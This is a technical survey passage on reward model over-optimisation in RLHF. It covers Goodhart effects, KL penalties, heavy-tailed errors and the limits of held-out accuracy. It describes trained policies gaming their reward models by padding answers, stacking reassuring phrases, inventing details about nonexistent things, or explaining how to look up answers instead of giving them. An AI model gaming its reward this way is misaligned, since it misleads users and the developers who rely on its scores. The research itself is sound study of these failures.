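Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for leaving the initial model works for similar reasons, since it keeps the policy where the data are. That holds only if the data came from something like the initial model. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies preference data that other models may have produced. In its example with three possible responses, the initial model can produce a bad response fairly often, but the dataset includes that response in only one comparison. If that comparison is labelled in favour of the bad response, DPO and several related methods learn to favour it too. With a probability of at least 10%, they lose more than 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale, whatever the size of the dataset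 and the strength of the penalty. These methods use no separate reward model, but the cause is the same lack of coverage.

### The optimiser chooses the new distribution

All these calculations take the policy's distribution as given. That is reasonable in ordinary covariate shift, such as when a hospital applies a diagnostic model to patients from another country, because the model's errors don't affect which patients arrive. In policy training, the new responses appear because the reward model scored them highly, including when those scores were wrong.

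*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this situation feedback covariate shift. The training data come from one distribution and then determine a new distribution of inputs, for instance through a fitted model that proposes designs. The new inputs receive labels according to the same relation between input and label as before. People's judgements stay fixed here too, so this is still covariate shift, but the new distribution depends on which examples happened to be in the training set.

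In *Beyond the training set* (2023), a protein design study, an algorithm searched for protein sequences that a trained model rated highly. The model's error was low on held-out data from the training distribution but rose sharply on the sequences the search proposed. Late in the search, most proposals failed basic requirements for a working protein.

The feedback also makes reweighting circular. *Is novelty predictable?* calls this a "chicken-and-egg dilemma" because the weights depend on which proteins the designer will propose, and those proposals depend on the model that the weights are supposed to improve. Ackermann and colleagues' rounds of retraining have the same problem, since each new reward model is suited to the policy that has just finished training, but the next policy trained with it shifts to different responses.

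Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study this problem in a simplified setting, with random inputs and a true reward that depends on one hidden direction. In Zhao's formula for the ideal policy, the learned score sets the importance weights, so a small average error on the original responses doesn't ensure a good policy. When Higuchi and colleagues fit a second reward model using weights from an imperfect first one, their error bound gains extra factors that depend on the first model, and they can guarantee a good policy only for a smaller range of β.

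The coverage coefficient doesn't capture this dependence either, because it measures only how far the policy has moved from the data, not whether it moved towards responses that the reward model overrates or underrates. Policy training optimises for high scores, so it favours the overrated responses.

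## Why does optimisation seek out the reward model's errors?

Best-of-n sampling and policy training both tend to favour responses that the reward model overrates. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four effects that go by this name.

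| Effect | What goes wrong | Example with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on its noise | Careless labels raise the score of a mediocre kind of answer |
| Extremal | Selection reaches extreme values, where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds | A response contains 50 reassuring phrases |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative | Informative answers tend to be long, so the policy pads its answers |
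| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the measure for its own goals | A policy works out how the reward model scores text and deliberately manipulates it |

The padding example comes from Gao and colleagues, who expect causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their experiments and consider their policies too weak for adversarial strategies. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, and they account for different parts of a reward model's error.

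### Noise within the data, extrapolation beyond it

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 16 responses then has an average score of 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.6, 2.3 and 2.3. More generally, the expected quality of a response with score s is

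s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

The score exaggerates the improvement, but stronger selection still produces better responses. This regressional Goodhart effect occurs even among responses just like the ones people compared, and it includes errors caused by noisy or scarce labels. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest Goodhart effect to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In the example, halving every score corrects the exaggeration. Best-of-n would still pick the same response, but the developer would no longer expect twice the real gain.

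Errors can also make good responses look bad, and optimisation then makes those responses rarer. This is harder to notice than overrating, which makes the overrated responses more common. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case in which the initial model is already the best available policy, but the dataset rarely includes the best response. About 10% of the time, unlucky labels lead DPO and several related methods to make that response much rarer, lowering performance by more than 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale.

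Extremal effects come in two forms. In the first, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the learned relation is a simplification that is accurate only where the data are. They mention fitting a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region. The linear bonus for reassuring phrases has this fault, since it omits a z² term that hardly matters up to three phrases but dominates at 50. In the second, a change in regime, the learned relation is correct in the observed region but a different one applies beyond it. That would happen if readers welcomed three reassuring phrases but took a fourth as a sign that the answer was dodging the question. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal effects can appear with little notice.

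The unknown constant k, which shifts the scores of responses that no chain of comparisons connects to the rest, doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. In a Goodhart effect, an existing relation between measure and goal breaks down, but here the data never established one.

### How small an error is enough

Zhao's formula for the ideal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). Take β = 0.05 and a kind of response with a probability of one in a million under the reference model. Suppose all other responses have the same score. The rare kind makes up half of the ideal policy's output when exp(r/β) reaches a million, where r is its lead over the rest. That requires a lead of

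0.05 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.69.

| Score lead | Predicted chance that people prefer it | Share of the ideal policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 14% |
| 0.69 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 99.8% |

So even a modest error in the reward model can be enough. It only has to predict that two thirds of people would prefer the rare kind of response, which corresponds to a lead of 0.69 points. The KL penalty is too small to prevent the shift at that lead. Giving half the output to the rare kind adds 6.2 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.31 points, but raises the average score by 0.35 points.

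Best-of-16 would sample a response of this kind about once in 60,000 prompts. A developer who tried the reward model with best-of-16 and read a few thousand of the winning responses would almost certainly see nothing wrong, whatever score the model gave such responses. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Whether or Where?*. If two reward models differ only in how they rank the top fraction δ of responses, best-of-n gives almost the same results with both until n is around 1/δ.

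In practice the other responses' scores vary, so the rare kind must outscore the best of the common ones rather than their average. Policy training also can't reinforce a response it never samples. A run of 600 updates with 512 responses each produces about 307,000 responses. If the policy didn't change, a one-in-a-million kind would have only a 26% chance of appearing even once.

But the policy does change, and each update starts from the result of the last. Once responses with four reassuring phrases have become common, the policy will sometimes write five. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the policy's KL divergence from the initial model grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, whereas best-of-n keeps searching close to the initial model. Policy training can therefore reach a rare kind of response if a series of intermediate responses leads to it, each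 scoring a little higher than the last, but it may never find one that no such series leads to.

### Measuring the decline

Gao and colleagues made the founding measurement of over-optimisation with the gold reward model described earlier. They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and found that two simple curves fit well:

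- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- policy training: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve returns to the initial policy's level at four times the KL divergence where it peaks, and the policy training curve does so at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They are less sure of the policy training formula near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

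Larger reward models had smaller values of β for both methods, so the gold score fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but training on the same comparisons four times was no better than training on them once. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

If the reward model's only fault were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising, so the decline must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal effects, which they link to the β term. In their example, a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keeps rewarding length in answers that are already too long. They link regressional effects to α. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and α is lower than the slope of that rise because optimisation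 selects partly for noise.

This reading is plausible, but the shape of the curves can't confirm it, because many mechanisms could produce a rise followed by a fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the policy training curve to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The curve fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d.

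The KL divergence is also a poor measure of how hard a method has optimised. Policy training had a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n at the same gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and policy training reached a higher peak gold score. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they suspect this result depends on their training settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. Its policy with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely, while a smaller and a larger policy did not collapse at similar KL divergences.

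### What newer experiments found

Aouad and colleagues asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, the true qualities of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of m draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations. The gain from optimisation should therefore grow like √(log M), provided that the KL budget is large enough to use the information. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score of their smallest reward model followed this curve (R² = 0.992). A curve in log M fitted almost as well (0.990), while curves in √M (0.803) and M (0.571) fitted much worse.

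√(log M) grows very slowly. Increasing M from 100,000 to a million comparisons raises it by less than 10%. The theory also implies that the useful KL budget grows with log M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies against proxy reward models built from the same two families. Their gold score was the average of two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models. At the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the rise in the proxy score was not matched by a rise in the gold score. However, the gold score levelled off and never ended more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In a single exploratory run with the KL coefficient cut from 0.005 to 0.001, the gold score fell by 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05.

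Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for the plateau. This would fit Gao and colleagues' results, since most of their runs had no KL penalty and their gold scores did fall. The plateau probably also shows how far real training stays from the ideal policy. With a KL coefficient of 0.005, a one-in-a-million kind of response would need a reward lead of only 0.07 to make up more than half of the ideal policy's responses.

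The study also shows which errors grow. The two proxies used in the policy training runs had learned from the same pool of comparisons and were both 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs. The researchers asked the finished policies about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, 300 in all, and separately asked them 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Proxy reward model | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
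|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before policy training) | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | None (before policy training) | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen proxy scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations on the two initial policies' responses. Policies trained against it almost always made things up. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to responses that looked diligent, and policies trained against it learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one.

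The policies agreed with users' wrong suggestions about as often after training as before. Both proxies scored such answers about the same as other answers, although the gold models scored them 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. So optimisation amplifies the errors that raise the score, while faults that the reward model merely fails to penalise tend to stay at their initial level.

Best-of-n sampling did not reveal every reward model error that policy training exploited. In the runs that paired a Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy, formatting such as headings and bullet points accounted for 35% of the unearned score by the end of policy training, but none of it in best-of-256. Formatting's share was negative early in policy training, so a developer who looked only at the first hundred updates would have missed this effect too.

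Results for best-of-n alone are mixed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose and then fell as n grew. Gui and colleagues tested four other reward models on the same problems and found no statistically clear decline up to n = 256. In public data where reward models had scored 32 answers per prompt on five tasks, they found only rare declines, all in code generation. With only 32 answers per prompt, though, a decline caused by the top 1% of responses would hardly show.

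### Heavy and light tails

The reassuring result for regressional effects depends on large errors being extremely rare, as they are under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimising a measure becomes useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become less likely. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, and light-tailed otherwise.

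In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out the consequence of this under a KL penalty. They take the responses whose error exceeds a large threshold t and raise their total probability to 10/t, which adds at least 10 points to the average score. The table shows the KL divergence this requires.

| Chance of an error above t under the reference model | t = 1,000 (1% of responses) | t = 1,000,000 (0.001% of responses) |
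|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |
| Normal (light tail) | about 5,000 nats | about 5 million nats |

With a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points with arbitrarily little KL divergence by producing more extreme responses less often. In the last column, it behaves like the reference model in 99,999 responses out of 100,000. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where the average score can be arbitrarily high while true quality is no better than the reference model's. Increasing β doesn't rule this out, because the KL divergence can be arbitrarily small. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a different divergence would prevent it for a broad class of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues add that such policies are only one family of those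 that score highly, and that training may well produce a different kind.

Light-tailed error is harmless if it is independent of quality. The score is V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error, so the exponential in Zhao's formula splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under the reference model, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, as long as that factor's average is finite. For a given β, the ideal policy's responses are just as good as if the reward model were perfect. The error only adds to the KL divergence, doubling it if V and X are normal with equal variances. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound as β approaches zero.

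Gui and colleagues obtain a similar division for best-of-n when true quality has a maximum and the error is independent of it.

| Distribution of the error | Quality of the selected response as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails on both sides) | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Student's t (heavy tails) | Eventually returns to the average of a random response |

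Whether an extreme score indicates high quality depends on how much less likely an error becomes with each additional point. If errors are normally distributed, each additional point reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the last, so a response with an extreme score very probably has high quality too. If errors are heavy-tailed, an additional point eventually makes almost no difference to the likelihood, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. In simulations up to n = 512, quality rose and then fell for the heaviest-tailed errors. For errors from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

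Kwa and colleagues examined which kind of tail two real reward models have, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 2 with Starling. The scores looked approximately normal except for Starling's on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings. The best one scored about 1.9 points above Llama's average response, but its log-probability under Llama was around −1,340. With β = 0.05, a string that improbable would need a lead of about 67 points to noticeably affect the ideal policy.

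That is good evidence that a KL penalty protects against individual strings of gibberish, including most of those that deliberate searches have found. It is weaker evidence about the tail as a whole, because a sample of 16,000 responses is too small to reveal much about one-in-a-million kinds of response, and a kind can be far more probable than any single string of that kind. Kwa and colleagues also measured scores rather than errors, though they argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors. A language model's reward has a maximum, so it cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but it matters whether the reward looks heavy-tailed over the range that a policy can reach.

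### When error depends on quality

These results leave a puzzle. If reward models have light-tailed errors, independence would imply that quality keeps rising, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that error and quality are not independent. (They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.)

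Even a slight dependence between error and quality can break the guarantee. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The error is zero for very good and very bad responses, and normal with standard deviation 2 for middling ones, whose quality is between −1 and 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores nearly all belong to middling responses with large errors, so selection stops improving quality once it reaches the top of the middling range. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because normal errors still favour the better responses within that range.) Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is normal but varies most for the worst responses, best-of-n eventually selects the worst responses.

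Not every kind of dependence does damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study quality and error that are jointly normal and may be correlated. Let a be the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. For a large score m, expected quality is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

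This relation between score and quality is a straight line, so if quality rises with the score, it keeps rising. For quality to rise and then fall, the relation must change direction at high scores, which is an extremal effect. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when quality is low. In that example, optimisation drives quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a lighter tail isn't always safer.

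A real reward model's errors are unlikely to be independent of quality, since both depend on the same text. Wang and colleagues' proxies overrated answers that adopted a wrong suggestion more than they overrated other answers, and the answers that adopted it were also worse. In the example of reassuring phrases, the number of phrases z fully determines both the value to readers and the linear model's error, 0.02z² − 0.06z. After the sixth phrase, each additional one lowers the value and increases the error.

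Suppose that only the number of reassuring phrases affects the score, and that each extra phrase makes a response ten times less likely under the reference model, which gives the score a light tail. The best of 16 responses then usually contains one reassuring phrase, and the best of 1,000 usually contains three, the number at which the linear model is exactly right. Best-of-n would regularly select responses with more than six only if n were in the millions.

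Under the ideal policy, each reassuring phrase multiplies a response's weight by exp(0.19/β)/10. With β = 0.1 this factor is 0.67, so longer strings of reassurance are rarer than shorter ones, and the average response contains about two phrases. With β = 0.05 the factor is 4.5, and the policy adds as many phrases as the length limit allows. The change happens abruptly when β falls below about 0.083, because the factor then exceeds 1 and the penalty no longer limits the number of phrases.

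## Why can accuracy on held-out pairs not reveal these errors?

The linear reward model that overrates reassuring phrases puts every pair of familiar responses in the right order. Its held-out pairwise accuracy is therefore as high as the noise in the labels allows, even though an ideal policy with a small β would fill every answer with reassurance. Developers rely on accuracy partly because measuring it requires only preference labels, not the true reward, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Accuracy can fail to reveal serious errors for four reasons, and collecting more test pairs helps with only one of them.

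### Training and test pairs come from the same distribution

A kind of response that is rare in the training pairs is equally rare in the held-out pairs. Suppose two reward models score all responses identically except those of one kind, which has probability ε. They can rank a pair differently only if at least one of its two responses is of that kind, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)², or slightly less than 2ε. Their accuracies can't differ by more than this, even on an unlimited test set.

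With ε = 0.001, the two models' accuracies differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. On a test set of 10,000 pairs, that is about 20 pairs, and less than half the standard error of an accuracy near 70%. Yet the two models can lead to opposite policies. For example, one might score the rare kind of response a point above everything else while the other scores it a point below. With β = 0.05, the first model's ideal policy then produces that kind more than 99.999% of the time, and the second's almost never does.

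### Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps

Accuracy counts a pair as correct whether the preferred response scores higher by 0.01 or by 10. The size of that margin matters whenever a policy has to trade off a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss.

Suppose a policy can either guess at an answer or admit that it doesn't know, and nine out of ten guesses are right. To readers, a right guess is worth 0.1 points more than an admission, and a wrong guess is worth 3 points less. Guessing therefore lowers the average value by 0.21 points (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 3). A reward model might score right guesses 0.5 points above admissions and wrong guesses 0.5 points below. It ranks all three kinds of answer correctly, so its accuracy on noiseless labels is 100%. But it gives guessing an average advantage of 0.4 points, so training on its scores would teach the policy to guess.

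*ResponseRank* proposes measuring this with the Pearson distance correlation. For random pairs of items, it correlates the true size of the gap between them with the predicted size, ignoring which item came out ahead. A value of 1 means the predicted gaps are right up to a change of scale, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about them. Real datasets don't include the true gaps, so nobody can compute the measure exactly outside artificial experiments.

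The held-out loss is easier to obtain, and it would expose this particular reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers would prefer a right guess to an admission only 52% of the time, but the reward model predicts 62%. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that developers may miss such calibration problems if they look only at benchmark scores. One part of *RewardBench 2* does check gaps in score. It uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

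### Accuracy averages, but optimisation selects the maximum

Best-of-n returns only the response at the top of the ranking, so one misplaced response can matter more than hundreds of others. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 responses to a prompt, ordering 999 of them perfectly but putting the worst one first. Best-of-n then selects the worst response, even though the model gets only 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs wrong and so has an accuracy of 99.8%.

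A different reward model might rank the best 999 responses in consecutive groups of three, with the order reversed within each group. It also gets 999 pairs wrong, but it selects the third-best response. The two models have the same accuracy on the same responses, and the test leaves out no rare region.

Picking the best of even a few responses is noticeably harder than ranking pairs. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote four responses to each task in different styles, then worded the prompt so that only one style suited it. The best of 24 reward models ranked 70% of pairs correctly, but none picked the right response out of four more than 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Models with similar pairwise accuracy can also differ much more in how often they pick the best response. On a test of answers about videos, *You Only Judge Once* (2026) lists two reward models with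 pairwise accuracies of 67.0% and 68.4%. The first picked the best answer 36.6% of the time and the second 44.8%.

### A finite test set misses rare kinds of response

The 10,000 held-out pairs in Gao and colleagues' experiment contained 20,000 responses. If none of them was of a certain kind, a developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the kind's probability was below about 1.5 in 10,000, since (1 − 0.00015)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A policy could switch to that kind entirely at a KL divergence of

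−log(0.00015) ≈ 8.8 nats.

Spread over a 200-token answer, that is 0.044 nats per token.

Researchers already optimise over distances like this. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the initial policy, but Aouad and colleagues' best-of-8,192 reaches 8.0 and Gao and colleagues' best-of-60,000 reaches 10.0. Policy training reaches a given gold score at a larger KL divergence than best-of-n does.

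Ordinary policy training may change the policy less than these totals suggest. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The paper takes this as a sign that most of the training made only small changes to the policy, similar in effect to choosing among the initial model's samples. But a smooth reward curve doesn't show which kinds of response became more common.

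A policy that could reach a rare kind of response with 8.8 nats won't necessarily do so. Shang and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only on sufficiently improbable responses, the policies trained on them stay close together for a limited time. Each response affects the update in proportion to its own probability, so rare responses have little influence at first. However, the maximum probability these responses can have for the theorem to apply shrinks exponentially with the training time T. In a simple case it contains the factor e⁻¹⁰ᵀ, which is 0.000045 at T = 1 and two in a billion at T = 2. The theorem also assumes a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients. It is a good reason to keep policy training short, but it doesn't show that a long run is safe.

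### Low average error and a bad policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) describe a general version of the problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a reward model's error as the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards over the data distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. They measure a policy's regret, its shortfall from the best policy, on a scale from 0 (the best policy) to 1 (the worst).

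Their theorem concerns policies with a regret of at least L. If the data give a total probability below ε to everything such a policy does, then the policy is optimal under some reward model with an error of at most ε.

When each action is a complete response, we can prove this by raising the true reward to its maximum value on every response that the bad policy produces. No score changes by more than the reward's full range, and the changed responses have a total probability below ε, so the average error, as a fraction of that range, is below ε. No response now scores higher than the bad policy's responses, so the bad policy is optimal under the changed reward. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures are possible with a KL penalty if the bad responses are rare enough under the reference model.

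They also prove that a sufficiently small average error guarantees low regret if the data give every possible action a positive probability. However, when each action is a complete response, the regret can be as large as the error divided by the probability of the least likely response. If that response is as improbable as the 200-token answer whose tokens each had a probability of one half, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below about 6 × 10⁻⁶².

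The theorem shows that a misleading reward model exists, but not that training will produce it. A network's inductive bias may rule out most of the reward functions that the proof allows, but evidently not all of them, since a top-ranked reward model scored optimised gibberish above GPT-5's answers. Held-out accuracy also provides a weaker guarantee than the theorem's error measure, because it doesn't capture how far any score is from its true value.

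### Any set of responses fixed in advance has this limit

It often helps to test a reward model on responses from other sources instead of on held-out pairs. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, tests on other datasets showed that explicit reward models had an advantage over implicit ones, which tests on held-out pairs had missed. When the researchers used one model of each kind to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO, the explicit model also produced the better policy, with a win rate against GPT-4 of 13.9%, compared with 11.1% for the implicit model's policy. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that leading methods for preventing reward hacking, which researchers had mostly tested on familiar data, struggle on unfamiliar data.

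However, two reward models can agree on any set of responses chosen before policy training and still differ elsewhere. An out-of-distribution benchmark covers responses that a held-out set does not, but the policy can still move to responses that are in neither.

Enlarging the held-out set reduces the problem only slowly. PPE, a benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), has 113,836 responses. Even if all of them were independent samples from the initial policy and none was of a certain kind, that kind could still have a probability of 2.6 in 100,000. Shifting the policy entirely to that kind would take 10.5 nats of KL divergence instead of 8.8. Christian and colleagues tested every one-token answer, but a developer can't do the same for longer answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already gives 16 billion two-token answers.

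Bias audits have the same limit, because they test only the biases that somebody thought of, in the amounts that somebody chose to try. A developer might take pairs of answers with the same content, add bullet points or extra length to one answer in each pair, and measure how much its score rises. An audit that added up to three reassuring phrases would show a small bonus that readers endorse. In *You Only Judge Once*, one policy trained against an ordinary single-response reward model came to answer every input with repeated exclamation marks, and its accuracy on a visual question-answering test fell to about zero. Few people would have thought to include exclamation marks in an audit before seeing this result. A developer who corrects every error that a fixed set reveals will still miss the errors that the set doesn't contain.

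Such tests still have some value because networks generalise. A reward model that does well on many kinds of unfamiliar response probably does well on some others too, but the tests can't guarantee that those include the responses an optimiser will find.

### What accuracy does predict

Accuracy would be an excellent guide if a reward model's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out this case. If a is the accuracy on noiseless labels, their equations simplify to

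share of the score gain that is real = sin²(π(a − ½)).

About 10% of the gain is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90%. A developer could infer the outcome of optimisation directly from the test result.

Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts outcomes by training ten reward models from Llama 3 on labels with different shares of deliberate mistakes. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. The researchers then compared the improvement from optimising each proxy with the improvement from optimising the gold model directly. They optimised with best-of-n and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for policy training, without a KL penalty.

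Several other studies address the same question. *RewardBench 2* scored 113 reward models and used them to choose among 16 answers. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) analysed 14 reward models choosing among 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against each of 13 reward models.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Correlation between accuracy and the result |
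|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* | Best-of-32 | 0.86 (Kendall, median of five benchmarks) |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Shang and colleagues | Policy training | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The coefficients are of different types, so small differences between rows mean little. But accuracy clearly predicts the results of mild selection better than those of policy training, because best-of-n stays close to the initial model. A kind of response that the initial model produces once in 10,000 samples makes up at most 0.16% of what best-of-16 selects, so nearly all the selected responses are of kinds that the test pairs cover well.

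Even a high correlation with best-of-n results only shows that more accurate reward models tend to select better answers than less accurate ones. It doesn't show that any of them selects well. In 30 of the 70 cases in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, the reward model did worse than a rule that always returned the answer in the same position, such as the seventh of the 32. (The comparison is a little harsh, because it uses whichever position turned out best.)

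Wen and colleagues' result for PPO may also somewhat overstate how well accuracy predicts outcomes. Their reward models differed mainly in how many random label mistakes they had learned from, a kind of fault that accuracy measures well. Even so, proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n selection grew stronger, while with another it fell for almost every proxy. Calibration was no better a predictor. A standard measure of calibration error correlated at only 0.17 with best-of-n results and 0.06 with PPO results. In a separate comparison, testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

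*RewardBench 2* found that higher benchmark scores went with better policies only up to a threshold. The study ran PPO with 17 reward models and averaged each policy's results over nine tasks. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good ones. Policy performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model had a top score. The paper reports the best checkpoint from each run, so its figures would not show a later decline from over-optimisation.

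Among strong reward models, higher accuracy may not predict better results in RLHF at all. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found a negative correlation between the top models' scores on the original RewardBench and their results in RLHF. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two language models that act as judges and explain their reasons before choosing a response. The judges' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward kept rising.

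Lai and colleagues blame judgements that are right for the wrong reasons. For example, a judge may correctly prefer a consoling reply to a cold one, but only because the consoling reply has bullet points. Another language model checked the reasons that two judges gave for their correct choices on one benchmark, and rejected 40% of Qwen3-14B's and 59% of RRM-32B's. If consoling replies usually have bullet points in the test pairs, a preference for either feature gives the same accuracy, but a policy can learn to produce the bullet points without the consolation. Two judges are too few to show that such judgements generally cause collapse, and a scalar reward model outputs only a score, so it gives no reasons that could be checked.

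Shang and colleagues tried to improve accuracy as a metric by ignoring mistakes that policy training is unlikely to exploit. Their version doesn't penalise a wrongly ranked pair if the rejected response scores below the initial policy's average, because training generally makes such responses rarer. This usually predicted results better, but the correlation still stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help. They conclude that improbable responses in the test set were not a main cause of the weak correlation. Improbable responses missing from the test set may still matter, but reweighting the existing pairs cannot test this.

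### Slow learning under an accurate reward model

A reward model can also produce disappointing results without making any mistakes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policy training is slow if the reward has low variance under the policy, meaning that the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy usually produces. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

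In one experiment, researchers compressed the scores of a gold reward model without changing their order. The model's accuracy was still 100%, but their variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models on the same scale. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly when trained with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones.

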